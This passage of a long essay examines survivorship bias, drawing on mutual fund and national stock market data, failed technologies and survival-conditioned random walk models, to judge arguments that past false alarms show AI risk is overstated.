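| Chance that a failure is listed, compared with a success | Upper bound from 20 clean cases | Upper bound from 100 clean cases |
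|---|---|---|
| The same | 14% | 3% |
| Half | 24% | 6% |
| One-fifth | 45% | 13% |
| One-tenth | 62% | 23% |
| One-hundredth | 94% | 75% |
| Zero | 100% | 100% |

If technologies that didn't fail are five times as likely to be listed as those that did, a hundred listed cases with no failures support about the same upper bound on the failure rate as twenty cases from an unfiltered list. As a rough rule, the effective number of cases is the number listed divided by s1/s0, where s1 is the probability that a technology that didn't fail is listed and s0 is the probability that a failed one is.

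If failures never reach the list, it will show none whether the true risk is 1% or 90%, and no correction can reveal which is right. Dunn and Beltran likewise argue that in drug safety, when a rule has kept every compound of some kind out of testing, reweighting the existing results cannot recover the missing results.

Epidemiologists routinely use this formula. To study a rare disease, they recruit a much larger share of patients than of healthy people, which inflates the odds of illness in their sample. *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) explains that in the standard statistical model this only adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) applies a similar correction when analysts have deliberately dropped many of the ordinary cases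 from a data set. The correction is easy here because the researchers designed the filter and know how strong it is.

Nobody designed the filter on Andreessen's list, and its strength is mostly guesswork. A crude test is to check such lists for known failures. Airships, asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs and thalidomide are missing from his examples of moral panics and from LeCun's, so s0 for those lists seems close to zero.

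Correcting for missing cases can also lower an estimate of risk. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) notes that public databases of AI incidents favor highly visible events, and a system that works without trouble would not normally appear in them. If half the cases on a list are failures, but failures are ten times as likely as successes to be listed, then there is really one failure for every ten successes, and the risk is about 9%. When the number of unreported incidents is unknown, the paper recommends giving a range that widens as the unreported share grows. The same method would suit the history of technology, although the range for the skeptics' lists might run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

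### Does the argument beg the question?

After the Toronto debate in 2023, critics accused Andreessen and LeCun of assuming what they set out to prove. The two men argue that people are probably overestimating the risks of AI because people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies. But anyone who warned against using airships for mass transport was right, so airships never come up as examples. According to the critics, the examples therefore show only that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turned out to be safe, which is close to true by definition. Applying this to AI requires already knowing that AI will turn out to be safe. The critics add that a list of dangerous technologies would support the opposite conclusion equally well.

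This is a fair criticism of the lists, but "begging the question" overstates it. The argument is circular only if failures could never be listed. If they are just less likely to be listed, a list without failures is still weak evidence for the premise. A skeptic could also replace Andreessen's examples with ones chosen without regard to how each technology turned out, and argue for the premise honestly.

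Historians could probably compile a list that includes failed technologies, because famous failures are among the best-documented events in the history of technology. Newsreel cameras filmed the *Hindenburg* burning, and thalidomide is probably better known today than any harmless sedative of the 1950s. Andreessen's list omits technologies that killed people, but they are easy to find in the archives.

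That answers the critics on conspicuous disasters, but it is less convincing for technologies that failed quietly, because historians tend to favor successes. The SAASS 22 wiki's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, a set of notes on an essay by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, mentions scholars' "preference for successful innovations". *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, advises students of technology to look at failures as well. Even careful historians who do so will find it hard to trace projects that never got beyond a laboratory notebook.

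Historians can't help at all with extinction because, as *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out, only extinction leaves no one to look back. Local harms leave survivors, lawsuits and newspaper reports. The damage to the ozone layer was global, but it also left plenty of evidence because people lived through it. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, would leave witnesses too, so their absence from the historical record is real evidence.

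The formula assumes that each technology enters or misses the list separately, so setting s0 = 0 for extinctions does not show that the clean record is worthless. The *Hindenburg* disaster removed airships from the list without affecting the other entries, whereas an extinction would remove the whole list and everyone who might have read it. The post's readers disagreed about whether people should correct for this at all.

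### How often past warnings were right

The best available figure comes from a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reviewed in Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur took 31 public controversies over the dangers of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and X-rays among the cases. Using decades of later research, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

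That is 58%, though with only 31 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 75%. Even 40% would contradict the claim that nearly all warnings are wrong. Lawless chose his cases because they were controversial, often before anyone knew how they would turn out, so his list is much fairer than the Pessimists Archive. It leaves out warnings that attracted little attention, but Mazur found that heavily promoted warnings were neither more nor less likely to be valid than others, which suggests that this omission did not distort the result much.

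Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution were right more often than warnings from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also right more often when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares.

Mazur did not count the technologies that drew no warning, so getting a likelihood ratio from the 58% requires assuming what share of new products at the time carried a serious health risk. If the share were one in ten (an invented figure), the odds of a serious risk would be 1 to 9 before a warning and 18 to 13 after it, so a warning would multiply the odds by about 12. If the share were half, a warning would multiply the odds by only 1.4.

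Hansen and Tickner started from the opposite end and collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. More than a quarter came from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that it did not exist. Their verdicts add up as follows:

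| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Only 4 of the 88 cases count as false positives, but much of that result comes from how the term is defined. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism is excluded only because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. A measure of the accuracy of warnings should count it as an error. The 32 unresolved cases can't be counted as either correct or false warnings. Two of the four false positives, the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and a feared return of corn blight, were not about the dangers of a new technology.

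The 28 "real" risks are also open to dispute. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) replied to *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), the journal article behind the chapter. Cox objected that the article's criteria could classify an uncertain or even nonexistent risk as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The chapter gives some grounds for this objection. It classifies monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. It also counts acid rain as real because it harmed some sensitive forests, although some of the original warnings were about much wider damage.

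Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They have good reason to say that lists of false alarms contain real hazards, since few people would now call the warnings about the ozone layer or about second-hand smoke and lung cancer false alarms. But their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings does not follow, because the agency had gone looking for missed warnings and nobody drew both kinds of error from a common list.

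Warnings of social and economic disaster seem to have been less accurate than the health warnings Mazur studied. In *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth reviewed long-standing anxieties about technology, including the fear that machines would leave people without work, and reached the conclusion stated in the title. The accuracy of past warnings therefore depends a good deal on which kind someone counts, and both kinds are very different from a warning of extinction.

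There may be no count of predictions that a technology would destroy society. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* reports that requests to several people in AI safety turned up no such dataset. The post proposes recording, for each warning, whether the people who gave it were also building the technology. A commenter suggested including "grey goo", the fear in the early 2000s that tiny self-copying machines would run out of control. It is a good candidate for a false alarm, but it is weak evidence that new technologies are safe, because engineers never managed to build the machines.

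## What finance found when it put failed funds and markets back

Survivorship bias is hard to measure in the skeptics' lists of technologies. It is easier to measure in finance, because a fund or stock exchange that closes usually leaves behind years of published prices. Economists have spent decades finding those prices and recalculating average returns with the failures included.

### Tracing the dead funds

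A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys shares with it. Management companies tend to close funds that do badly or merge them into others, and many commercial databases include only the funds still operating. One Morningstar product listed returns back to 1976, but only for funds that had lasted to the end of the period.

Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, tried to trace every diversified American share fund that had existed between January 1962 and December 1995. They found 2,071, of which 725 had disappeared, mostly through mergers and liquidations. The dead funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The researchers could find no exact closing date for 250 of the dead funds, and no returns for 53 of those, often because the fund had been too small for any publication to list. Even their full sample therefore slightly overstates fund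 returns, and their estimate of the bias is probably a little low.

They then calculated the average return twice for every possible sample period within those 34 years, once using only the funds that survived to the end of the period and once using all the funds.

| Length of sample | Survivorship bias per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07% |
| 5 years | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 0.66% |
| 20 years | 0.94% |
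| 30 years | 1.04% |

The bias grows with the length of the sample and levels off at about 1% a year. More funds die over a longer period, but that alone doesn't explain the growth. Suppose companies close a fund whenever its return in a single year falls below some threshold, and one year's return has no influence on the next. The survivors would then be the funds that cleared the threshold every year, so the bias would be the same each year and averaging over more years wouldn't change it.

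Real companies consider several years of returns when deciding whether to close a fund. Suppose they close a fund when its total return over two years is too low. A return from 1990 then counts toward the decisions at the end of both 1990 and 1991, while a return from the last year of the data has counted toward only one. Survivors' returns are therefore less inflated in the final year than in earlier years. The final year makes up all of a one-year sample but little of a thirty-year sample, so the bias is larger in longer samples. When Carhart and colleagues simulated funds that died at about the real rate, a one-year rule gave a bias of 0.40% at every sample length, while a five-year rule gave 0.20% for a one-year sample and 0.66% for a thirty-year sample.

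People also abandon technologies slowly, as they did asbestos, so a list of recent technologies has been filtered less than a list of old ones.

Estimates for hedge funds are usually higher, at around 2% to 3% a year, partly because those funds choose whether to report their results. The bias can be larger still when most of the original cases have left the sample. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, compared the 252 current members of an Indian index of small companies with all 1,437 stocks that appeared to have belonged to it since 2016. The current members had returned 26.2% a year and the full set 21.2%. The comparison is rough because the exchange does not publish past membership, so Ranse inferred it from the value of shares traded. The gap also isn't purely between successes and failures, since a third of the stocks had left because they had grown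 too big for the index, and only 16% had left the exchange altogether.

Leaving out dead funds can also hide a pattern. Carhart and colleagues found that survivors' records understate how reliably good funds stay good and bad funds stay bad, though one might expect them to exaggerate it. Funds that had done badly for years were the most likely to be missing, so the survivors that had once done badly had mostly recovered. Something similar probably happens with technologies. Planes crashed often in their early decades and later became very safe, so a list of surviving technologies makes early accidents look like a poor guide to later ones. Such a list leaves out airships, which had early accidents and kept having them.

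### Stock markets that closed

The same problem arises with national stock markets. Over the past century, shares in the United States have returned about 6% a year more than short-term safe assets such as government bills. Economists have long puzzled over the size of this gap, called the equity premium. Most of the research used data from the United States, where shares turned out to do exceptionally well.

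Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, faster than those of any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $100 would grow to about $2,350 at the American rate and about $180 at the median rate.

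Many of these markets had closed at some point, and the two economists had to decide how to treat the gaps. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how they did this in an early version of the study. A world index that counted each market only since its most recent interruption gained 5.35% a year. Linking prices across temporary closures reduced this to 4.86%, and assuming that every failed market had lost half its value reduced it to 4.74%. In the published article, they assumed a loss of 75%. Any such figure is a guess, because the price records end while prices are falling. Markets that closed for good had fallen by 27% in the year before closing, compared with 16% for those that later reopened.

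The correction for interrupted and failed markets was about 0.6 percentage points a year, while the gap between the United States and the median country was 3.5 points. Most of that gap comes from picking the most successful country after the fact. Economists sometimes call this success bias, and it would remain even if no stock market had ever closed.

Jorion and Goetzmann also had to leave out dividends, the cash that companies pay to shareholders. *The Worldwide Equity Premium* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2006) reports that the pair could find dividends from before 1970 for only four markets besides the United States and Britain. The gap is serious because dividends in the seventeen countries the paper covers averaged 4.5% of share prices a year, about as much as the whole equity premium, and varied a good deal between countries.

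The United States looks much less exceptional when dividends are included. From 1900 to 2005, American shares returned 6.5% a year after inflation, compared with 5.2% for the rest of the world. South Africa, Australia and Sweden did better than the United States. Shares returned more than government bills in all seventeen countries.

Those seventeen countries had all kept records for the entire 106 years, so they were survivors themselves. Dimson and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. They estimated that the missing markets had held about 10% of the value of the world's shares at the start, with Russia accounting for just under 5%, Austria-Hungary for about 2% and China for 0.4%. Suppose that all of them lost everything. Someone who had invested across the whole world in 1900 would then have ended up with 90% of what the survivors' record implies. Spread over 106 years, that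 means multiplying each year's growth by

0.9^(1/106) ≈ 0.999

which lowers the return by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Since some of the missing markets did not lose everything, the true correction is probably smaller.

Another reason the equity premium needs less correction than share returns is that bills and bonds usually did badly in the countries where shares did badly. German bondholders, for example, lost everything in the hyperinflation of 1922–23. The premium is the return on shares minus the return on bills or bonds, so a disaster that lowers both returns has less effect on it.

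Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's early database was criticized for including mainly markets that had fared reasonably well, according to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?*, and they have since widened it. The latest edition, London Business School's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026), covers 35 markets individually and adds a 90-country world index. In their summary of that edition, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) put the return on American shares for 1900–2025 at 6.6% a year after inflation. Shares were the best-performing asset in all 21 countries with continuous records. Developed markets returned 8.5% a year in dollars before inflation, and emerging markets 6.9%. That gap is noticeable, but shares still have a good average record over 126 years and a much wider set of markets.

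### Records that begin after the bad years

A country can stay on the list and still have a misleading record, because the record may start too late. Dimson and colleagues call this "easy data" bias: researchers use the figures that are easiest to get, which tend to be recent and to leave out wars and their aftermath. Across sixteen countries, shares returned an average of 3% a year more in the periods covered by the most widely cited earlier sources than over the whole of 1900–2000. That difference is far larger than the 0.1% that the vanished markets could account for. *Long run asset returns* (Chambers, Dimson and colleagues, 2023) still lists easy data bias among four common problems with historical return data.

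Japan shows how much a starting date can matter. Its shares lost 96% of their real value between 1939 and 1948, then gained 1,565% between 1949 and 1959. Investors multiplied their money almost seventeenfold if the record begins in 1949, but lost about a third of it if the record begins ten years earlier. German shares lost 88% in the earlier period, which reduces their 42-fold gain in the 1950s to a fivefold gain overall.

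A widely used British share index began in 1919, so it left out the wartime losses. For the years up to 1935, it followed thirty shares that its compilers had chosen from the largest companies of 1935, which no investor in 1919 could have identified. When Dimson and colleagues replaced it with an index that an investor could have followed at the time, the average equity premium for 1919–35 fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

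Goetzmann and Jorion (1999), in *Re-Emerging Markets*, simulated countries whose markets disappear from view and later return. They found that returns were systematically lower before a market emerged than afterward, and that the bias was related to how short the recorded history was. This is compatible with the finding that longer mutual fund samples were more biased, because researchers chose the length of those samples, whereas an emerging market usually has a short record because investors started paying attention only once it was doing well.

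Technologies have easy data too. Jet airliners have an excellent safety record if the count starts in recent decades, but in 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in commercial service, broke up in flight within three months of each other. A skeptic who cites today's jets is describing a technology that has had several decades of fixes, while a forecast about AI has to include the early years.

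### The chance of losing money over thirty years

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the long run?*, tried to address all these problems at once, and studied bad outcomes instead of averages. They gathered returns for 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019, about 2,700 years of data. They kept the periods of war, hyperinflation and closed exchanges that other researchers had skipped. They also decided when a country counted as developed using information that people could plausibly have had at the time, so that later success did not determine which countries were included.

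Even 2,700 years of data contain few separate thirty-year periods, so the researchers used a simulation method called a bootstrap. A computer draws blocks of consecutive months at random from the historical returns and joins them until they make up thirty years. Using whole blocks preserves some of the tendency of bad months to follow one another. The computer repeats the process a million times, and the share of simulated investors who lose money is the estimated chance of a loss.

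In the full sample, an investor had a 12.1% chance of losing money after inflation over thirty years, compared with 1.2% in the American data alone. In a summary of their work, Anarkulova and colleagues note that Japanese shares lost 21% of their real value over the thirty years after 1989, when Japan had the world's largest stock market. Based on American data alone, the probability of a result that bad would have been 0.5%.

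The broader sample made shares look much riskier than people had thought, but the supposedly safe alternatives were more likely to lose money. *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (2021), a follow-up by the same economists, put the thirty-year chance of a loss after inflation at 13% for domestic shares, 27% for bonds and 37% for bills.

A more recent paper questions how much anyone can learn from such comparisons. Dzemski, Farago and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions*, point out that 120 years of data contain only four separate thirty-year periods, and show that resampling the months does not get around this. Take the simple case in which returns in different years are independent. If σ is the yearly volatility of returns, n is the number of years of data and T is the number of years an investor holds shares, the standard error of the estimated T-year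 return (in logarithms) is

T × σ ÷ √n

With volatility of 20%, 120 years of data and a thirty-year investment, this comes to 0.55. The 90% confidence interval then runs from about 0.4 to 2.5 times the estimate. Simulating a million investors doesn't narrow the interval, because they all reuse the same months of data.

Using data from 21 countries since 1900, Dzemski and colleagues estimated the real return over thirty years for an investor at the 5th percentile, who does worse than 95% of others. That investor would lose 55% based on the global data but gain 14% based on the American data. The 90% intervals ran from an 80% loss to a 3% loss for the world, and from a 57% loss to a 204% gain for the United States. When they compared the United States with the world as a whole, the difference was statistically significant at the 5th percentile but not at the median. After they corrected for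 testing many countries, nearly all the significant differences disappeared, including the American one.

That allowance seems right, because economists single out the United States for how well its shares did, and the best of 21 countries will look special even if all of them face the same odds. But the American interval at the 5th percentile includes the global estimate, so American data alone could not have shown that a thirty-year loss was as unlikely as 1.2%.

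Adding countries also provides less information than their number suggests, because stock markets rise and fall together. If a common factor explains about a third of the variation in returns, thirty countries provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Technologies also share engineers, laws and political conditions. If a hundred technologies carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper bound on the risk would be 26% instead of 3%, even with no failures missing from the list.

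### Average returns and bad outcomes

Broadening the sample changed the estimated chance of a bad outcome more than it changed the estimated average. The figures below show what $1 becomes after thirty years, adjusted for inflation. Those in the top row come from investment writer Steve LeCompte's account of a 2020 draft by Anarkulova and her co-authors.

| Estimate | American data only | Many countries |
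|---|---|---|
| Final value (LeCompte) | $8.03 | $7.34 |
| Median value (Dzemski and colleagues) | $6.97 | $4.07 |
| Value at the 5th percentile (Dzemski and colleagues) | $1.14 | $0.45 |
| Chance of a real loss (Anarkulova and colleagues) | 1.2% | 12.1% |

The contrast is less clear than it looks from the top and bottom rows. Anarkulova and her co-authors describe the mean and median outcomes in the American data as "considerably better". The chance of a loss also depends heavily on the median. If we fit a bell curve to the logarithms of the estimates by Dzemski and colleagues, the chance of a loss is about 4% with the American figures and 15% with the global ones. Lowering the American median to the global level, while keeping the spread the same, raises the chance of a loss to 10%. So a good part of the increase comes from a modest fall in typical returns, compounded over thirty years.

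The stock markets of 1900 give a cleaner example. At least 33 of today's countries had stock exchanges then, and the 2006 database covered seventeen of them. None of those seventeen markets became permanently worthless, but investors lost everything in two of the missing ones, Russia and China. Including the missing markets raises the share of total losses from 0 in 17 to at least 2 in 33, or 6%. It lowers the world's average return by no more than 0.1 percentage points a year, because the missing markets held only a tenth of the money.

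The 95% upper bound for seventeen clean cases is 16%. Someone who used that bound, rather than assuming zero risk, would have allowed for a rate of 6%. But this was partly luck, because a database that requires a continuous record could never have included a market that failed.

Schlott's historical argument that technology makes lives better is about an average. Including abandoned technologies would probably change that average very little, since many were in limited use when people gave them up. The argument that new technologies don't end in disaster depends instead on how often rare bad outcomes occur, and a few missing cases can change that frequency completely. Historians could look for missing accidents, bans and poisonings much as economists looked for dead funds, but they could not find a case of human extinction that way.

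## How conditioning on survival raises an average, and by how much

When economists have no data on the markets that disappeared, they need a model to estimate how much those markets would have changed the average. *Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Ross, 1995) presents the best-known one and examines what happens to the usual statistics of finance when researchers have data only for the markets that lasted.

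### A market that can die

Goetzmann (2000), in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, describes the model as a random walk with a drift and a lower bound that no price comes back from. It works like this:

1. The price of a national stock market wanders at random. Its drift is its average growth per year, and its volatility, σ, measures how far it typically strays from that average in a year.
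2. There is a floor. If the price ever touches it, the market closes for good.
3. A historian working a century later has figures only for the markets that never touched the floor, and averages their growth.

The historian's average is too high because a market's chance of surviving depends on what its price does. Suppose 200 markets open, and in the first month half rise and half fall. Those that rise have a 55% chance of lasting the century, and those that fall have a 45% chance. The historian will find 100 survivors, 55 of which began with a rise, even though every market was equally likely to rise or fall.

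The same argument gives an exact formula. Let x be the distance from the price to the floor, measured in logarithms so that growth in different years simply adds up. Let S be the chance of surviving to the end of the century from that distance, and S′ the slope of S, meaning how fast the chance improves as x grows. Now divide time into very short steps of length dt, in each of which x goes up or down by a small amount h, with h² = σ² dt. After a rise, the chance of survival is about S + hS′, and after a fall it is about S − hS′. If rises and falls are equally likely to begin with, rises make up a share ½(1 + hS′/S) of the steps that survivors take at that point. Their average step is therefore h²S′/S, or σ²S′/S per unit of time. With the true drift added back in, this becomes

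drift among survivors = true drift + σ² × S′/S

The last term is the bias. It is large when prices swing widely and when a small rise greatly increases the chance of survival, as it does just above the floor. *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition* (Monthus and Mazzolo, 2022) gives a general version that covers many other conditions on a path's future. According to *Strongly constrained stochastic processes* (2019), the selection changes only the drift and leaves the variance the same, so the historian cannot detect the bias by looking for unusually small day-to-day price changes among the survivors.

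### A premium from nothing

Let the price stand for the value of shares relative to government bills, and set its true drift to zero. A typical investor in shares then does no better than one who holds bills. If volatility is 20% a year and the floor is at half the starting price, 27% of markets survive a century. The survivors' average growth is 1.9% a year, all of it produced by selection, and most of it comes early:

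| Years since the start | Survivors' growth per year at that point | True growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 75 | 0.9% | 0% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 0% |

Growth slows partly because most survivors have risen well above the floor, where another rise adds little to their chances, and partly because they have less time left in which to fail. Mutual funds showed a similar pattern, with survivors' returns least inflated in the final year. Brown and colleagues point out that when returns are higher at the start than near the end, statistical tests reject the random walk hypothesis for prices too often. Goetzmann adds that surviving markets seem to return to normal after extreme movements, because markets that keep drifting toward an extreme are less likely to survive.

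If technologies behave at all like this, the early years of the successful ones are the most misleading part of their record. A technology that was nearly abandoned in its first decade but survived probably had better luck in that decade than its designers could reasonably have expected.

The bias grows with volatility. With the same floor and no true growth, survivors gain 0.7% a year if volatility is 10%, and 3.1% if it is 30%. Someone comparing these survivors would conclude that riskier markets have higher returns, which is the "spurious relationship" between return and risk that Brown and colleagues describe. A higher floor also increases the bias, as Goetzmann reports. With volatility at 20%, moving the floor from a tenth of the starting price to half of it raises the survivors' growth from 0.8% to 1.9%.

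The worst case is a market whose true drift is negative. Monthus and Mazzolo give formulas for paths that never reach the floor, however long they run. If the true drift is zero or negative, the survivors' drift is σ²/x, whatever the true drift is. So even with perfect data on the survivors, a historian could not tell whether they came from a market that goes nowhere on average or one that steadily loses money.

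### How likely failure must have been

Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, objected to explaining the whole equity premium by survival, because a large bias requires a very high chance of failure. In the example above, 73% of markets had to fail to produce a bias of 1.9% a year.

A simple identity shows why the two go together. Let q be the chance of failure, s the survivors' average return and f the failures' average return. The true average is (1 − q)s + qf. Subtracting this from s gives

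bias = q × (s − f)

The bias is therefore the chance of failure times the gap between survivors and failures. In the example, survivors gained 1.86 in natural logarithms over the century, while failures lost 0.69, the logarithm of two. Multiplying the gap of 2.55 by the 73% chance of failure gives a bias of 1.86, or about 1.9% a year.

Suppose that survivors earn 6 points a year more than bills, that 4 of those points are bias, and that a market that fails wipes out its investors. The gap between survivors and failures in a given year is then 106 points, so the yearly chance of failure must be 4/106, or about 4%. A market with that risk has only about a 2% chance of lasting a century. The survivorship explanation is even less plausible if failures are milder. If investors lose only half their money when a market fails, the yearly chance of failure has to be about 7% to produce the same bias,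 and fewer than one market in a thousand would last the century.

Li and Xu went further than this identity. They set up a general framework for modeling survival and derived a mathematical relationship between the average bias and the chance of survival as it stood at the start. One relationship of this kind follows from the drift formula. Over T years, chance alone typically moves a market's average yearly return by σ/√T, which is 2 points for a volatility of 20% and a century of data. Selecting survivors can raise the average by k times that amount only if the chance of survival was no higher than

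e^(−k²/2)

This ceiling holds for any rule about which paths survive, with or without a floor, as long as prices move continuously. It comes from relative entropy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which Monthus and Mazzolo use to gauge how rare the imposed condition is. The table compares the ceiling with the case of sudden ruin, again for survivors who earn 6 points a year more than bills.

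| Bias per year | Chance of lasting a century if failure is sudden and total | Highest possible chance if prices move continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39% | 88% |
| 2 points | 15% | 61% |
| 4 points | 2% | 14% |
| 6 points | 0.3% | 1% |

Survival bias can therefore explain the whole premium only if the American market had at most about a 1% chance of surviving the century. Li and Xu thought such odds unrealistic given the history of the world's markets, and concluded that survival bias in the American data was unlikely to be significant. The record of total losses supports their view. Investors lost everything in 2 of the at least 33 markets that existed in 1900, a rate of about 0.06% a year.

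The objection is much weaker against a bias of one or two points. Van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?* that survivorship explains about a third of the American premium over the past century, or roughly 2 points a year. They study crashes, and infer how likely one was in the United States partly from what happened in other countries. Markets crash much more often than they disappear permanently, so some of the disagreement with Li and Xu is probably about what counts as failure. Neither paper supports the idea that survivorship explains most of the premium.

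### The same test for technologies

Critics of the argument from the safe record also have to answer Li and Xu's objection. Suppose people have developed 50 dangerous technologies, each with a true risk of existential catastrophe of 1 in 10. The chance of surviving all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Anyone who thinks survivorship bias masks a risk that high must also think that humanity survived against odds of about 200 to 1.

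| True risk per dangerous technology | Chance of a clean record with 5 | Chance of a clean record with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% |

This is a good argument against a long list of dangerous technologies with a high risk for each, but not against a short list. If only five technologies so far could have ended humanity, and each had a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, the odds of surviving all five would still be better than even.

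The test also doesn't rule out risks that most people would find alarming. A risk of 1 in 50 per technology is quite compatible with a clean record of 50, but it would mean a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 50.

Li and Xu could also judge whether a failure rate was realistic by looking at other countries, where markets had failed and people had lived to record it. Nobody can make that check here, because we have no other civilizations to compare with ours. It is also disputed whether the improbability of a clean record counts as evidence at all when failure would have removed the observer.

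### Estimates that allow for survival

When researchers see only survivors, an obvious remedy is to build that fact into the estimate. Amaya, Boudreault and McLeish (2019), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of first-passage structural credit risk models*, tested this on companies. In their model, the value of a company's assets changes randomly, and the company defaults the first time that value falls to the level of its debts. This is the same model as the stock market with a floor.

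The naive method ignores the floor and picks the growth rate that makes a company's observed prices most likely. The conditional method divides the likelihood of those prices by the probability that the company survived, and picks the rate that maximizes the result. Amaya and colleagues proved that this is the rate at which surviving companies would, on average, have finished where this company did.

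The naive method always overestimates growth, while the conditional method always underestimates it, often by more. Survivors usually finish the year well above their debts. If a company finishes barely above them, only an enormous negative growth rate would make that an average result for a survivor, so the conditional method estimates such a rate. The estimate falls without limit as the company's final value approaches its debts, and a few such companies can pull the average estimate far below the truth.

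Amaya and colleagues give an example with invented figures. A company has assets worth one and a half times its debts, volatility of 30% and true growth of 5% a year. Its chance of defaulting within a year is 17%. With a year of data, the naive method gives an average growth estimate of 13.5%, which implies an 11% chance of default. The conditional method gives an average estimate of −13.5%, which implies a 36% chance.

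To correct this, they added a step. For each possible true growth rate, they calculated the average estimate the conditional method would give, then chose the rate whose average matched their actual estimate. They applied all three methods to 13,794 companies, using share prices from 1979 to 2016.

| | Naive | Conditional | Conditional, with the further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk of a risky company, early 1980s recession | 15% | 40% | 25% |
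| Default risk of a risky company, worst of the 1990–91 recession | 45% | 85% | 60% |
| Share of companies above a fixed risk threshold in 2000 | 7.1% | 12.7% | 9.2% |

In all three rows, the simple correction is further above the third estimate than the naive method is below it. The third column is also only an estimate, since nobody knows the real default risk of these companies. Amaya and colleagues leave open whether their method predicts bankruptcies any better.

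Simulations are more informative because the true growth rate is known. Amaya and colleagues report average estimates from all three methods for 30 combinations of starting value, growth rate and length of record. In the 18 cases where the chance of default was above 5%, their own method came closest to the truth. In the other 12, where the chance was below 3%, the naive method did best. One would expect this from Li and Xu's argument, because when failure was unlikely there is hardly any bias to remove and the correction mostly adds error.

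Conditioning on survival removes all information about risk from a count of technologies that caused no existential catastrophe, at least for catastrophes that would have left nobody alive. If each of n technologies carried a risk p, the likelihood of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The probability that humanity survived them all is also (1 − p)^n, so dividing one by the other gives 1, whatever p is. Before the division, a clean record of 50 technologies favors a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a risk of 1 in 10 by about 185 to 1, but afterward it favors neither. A company's share price, by contrast, still carries some information about its prospects after the correction, because survivors finish at different distances from the floor.

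## When a survivor's record needs no correction

Robert Stambaugh, a finance professor at the Wharton School, showed in *Inference About Survivors* (2011) that a survivor's record often doesn't need correcting, although dividing by the chance of survival assumes that it does. He distinguished sampling bias, which is the gap between an estimate's average over repeated samples and the true value, from conditional inference, which concerns what someone should believe about an unknown quantity given the evidence they have. An estimate can have a large sampling bias and still be exactly what an investor should believe.

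### Two averages from one simulation

Stambaugh simulated many imaginary assets. Each had a true mean return between −20% and 20% a year, with every value equally likely, and 120 months of returns with a volatility of 15% a year. An asset survived if its total return over the ten years was above −10%.

Survivors with a recorded return of 5% had true means that averaged 5%, so their records were right on average. When survivors were grouped by true mean instead, those with a true mean of 5% had an average recorded return of 6.3%, which was 1.3 points too high.

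A smaller example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of fund and three equally likely kinds of luck, and every fund with a record below 5% closes.

| True mean | Record with bad luck | Record with neutral luck | Record with good luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5% (closes) | 0% (closes) | 5% |
| 5% | 0% (closes) | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

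The funds in the middle row have a true mean of 5%. The unlucky ones close, and the rest have records of 5% and 10%, which average 7.5%, so sampling bias raises the average record by 2.5 points. The funds in the three cells with a record of 5% have true means of 0%, 5% and 10%, which average 5%. Closures don't affect this average because no fund with a record of 5% closes.

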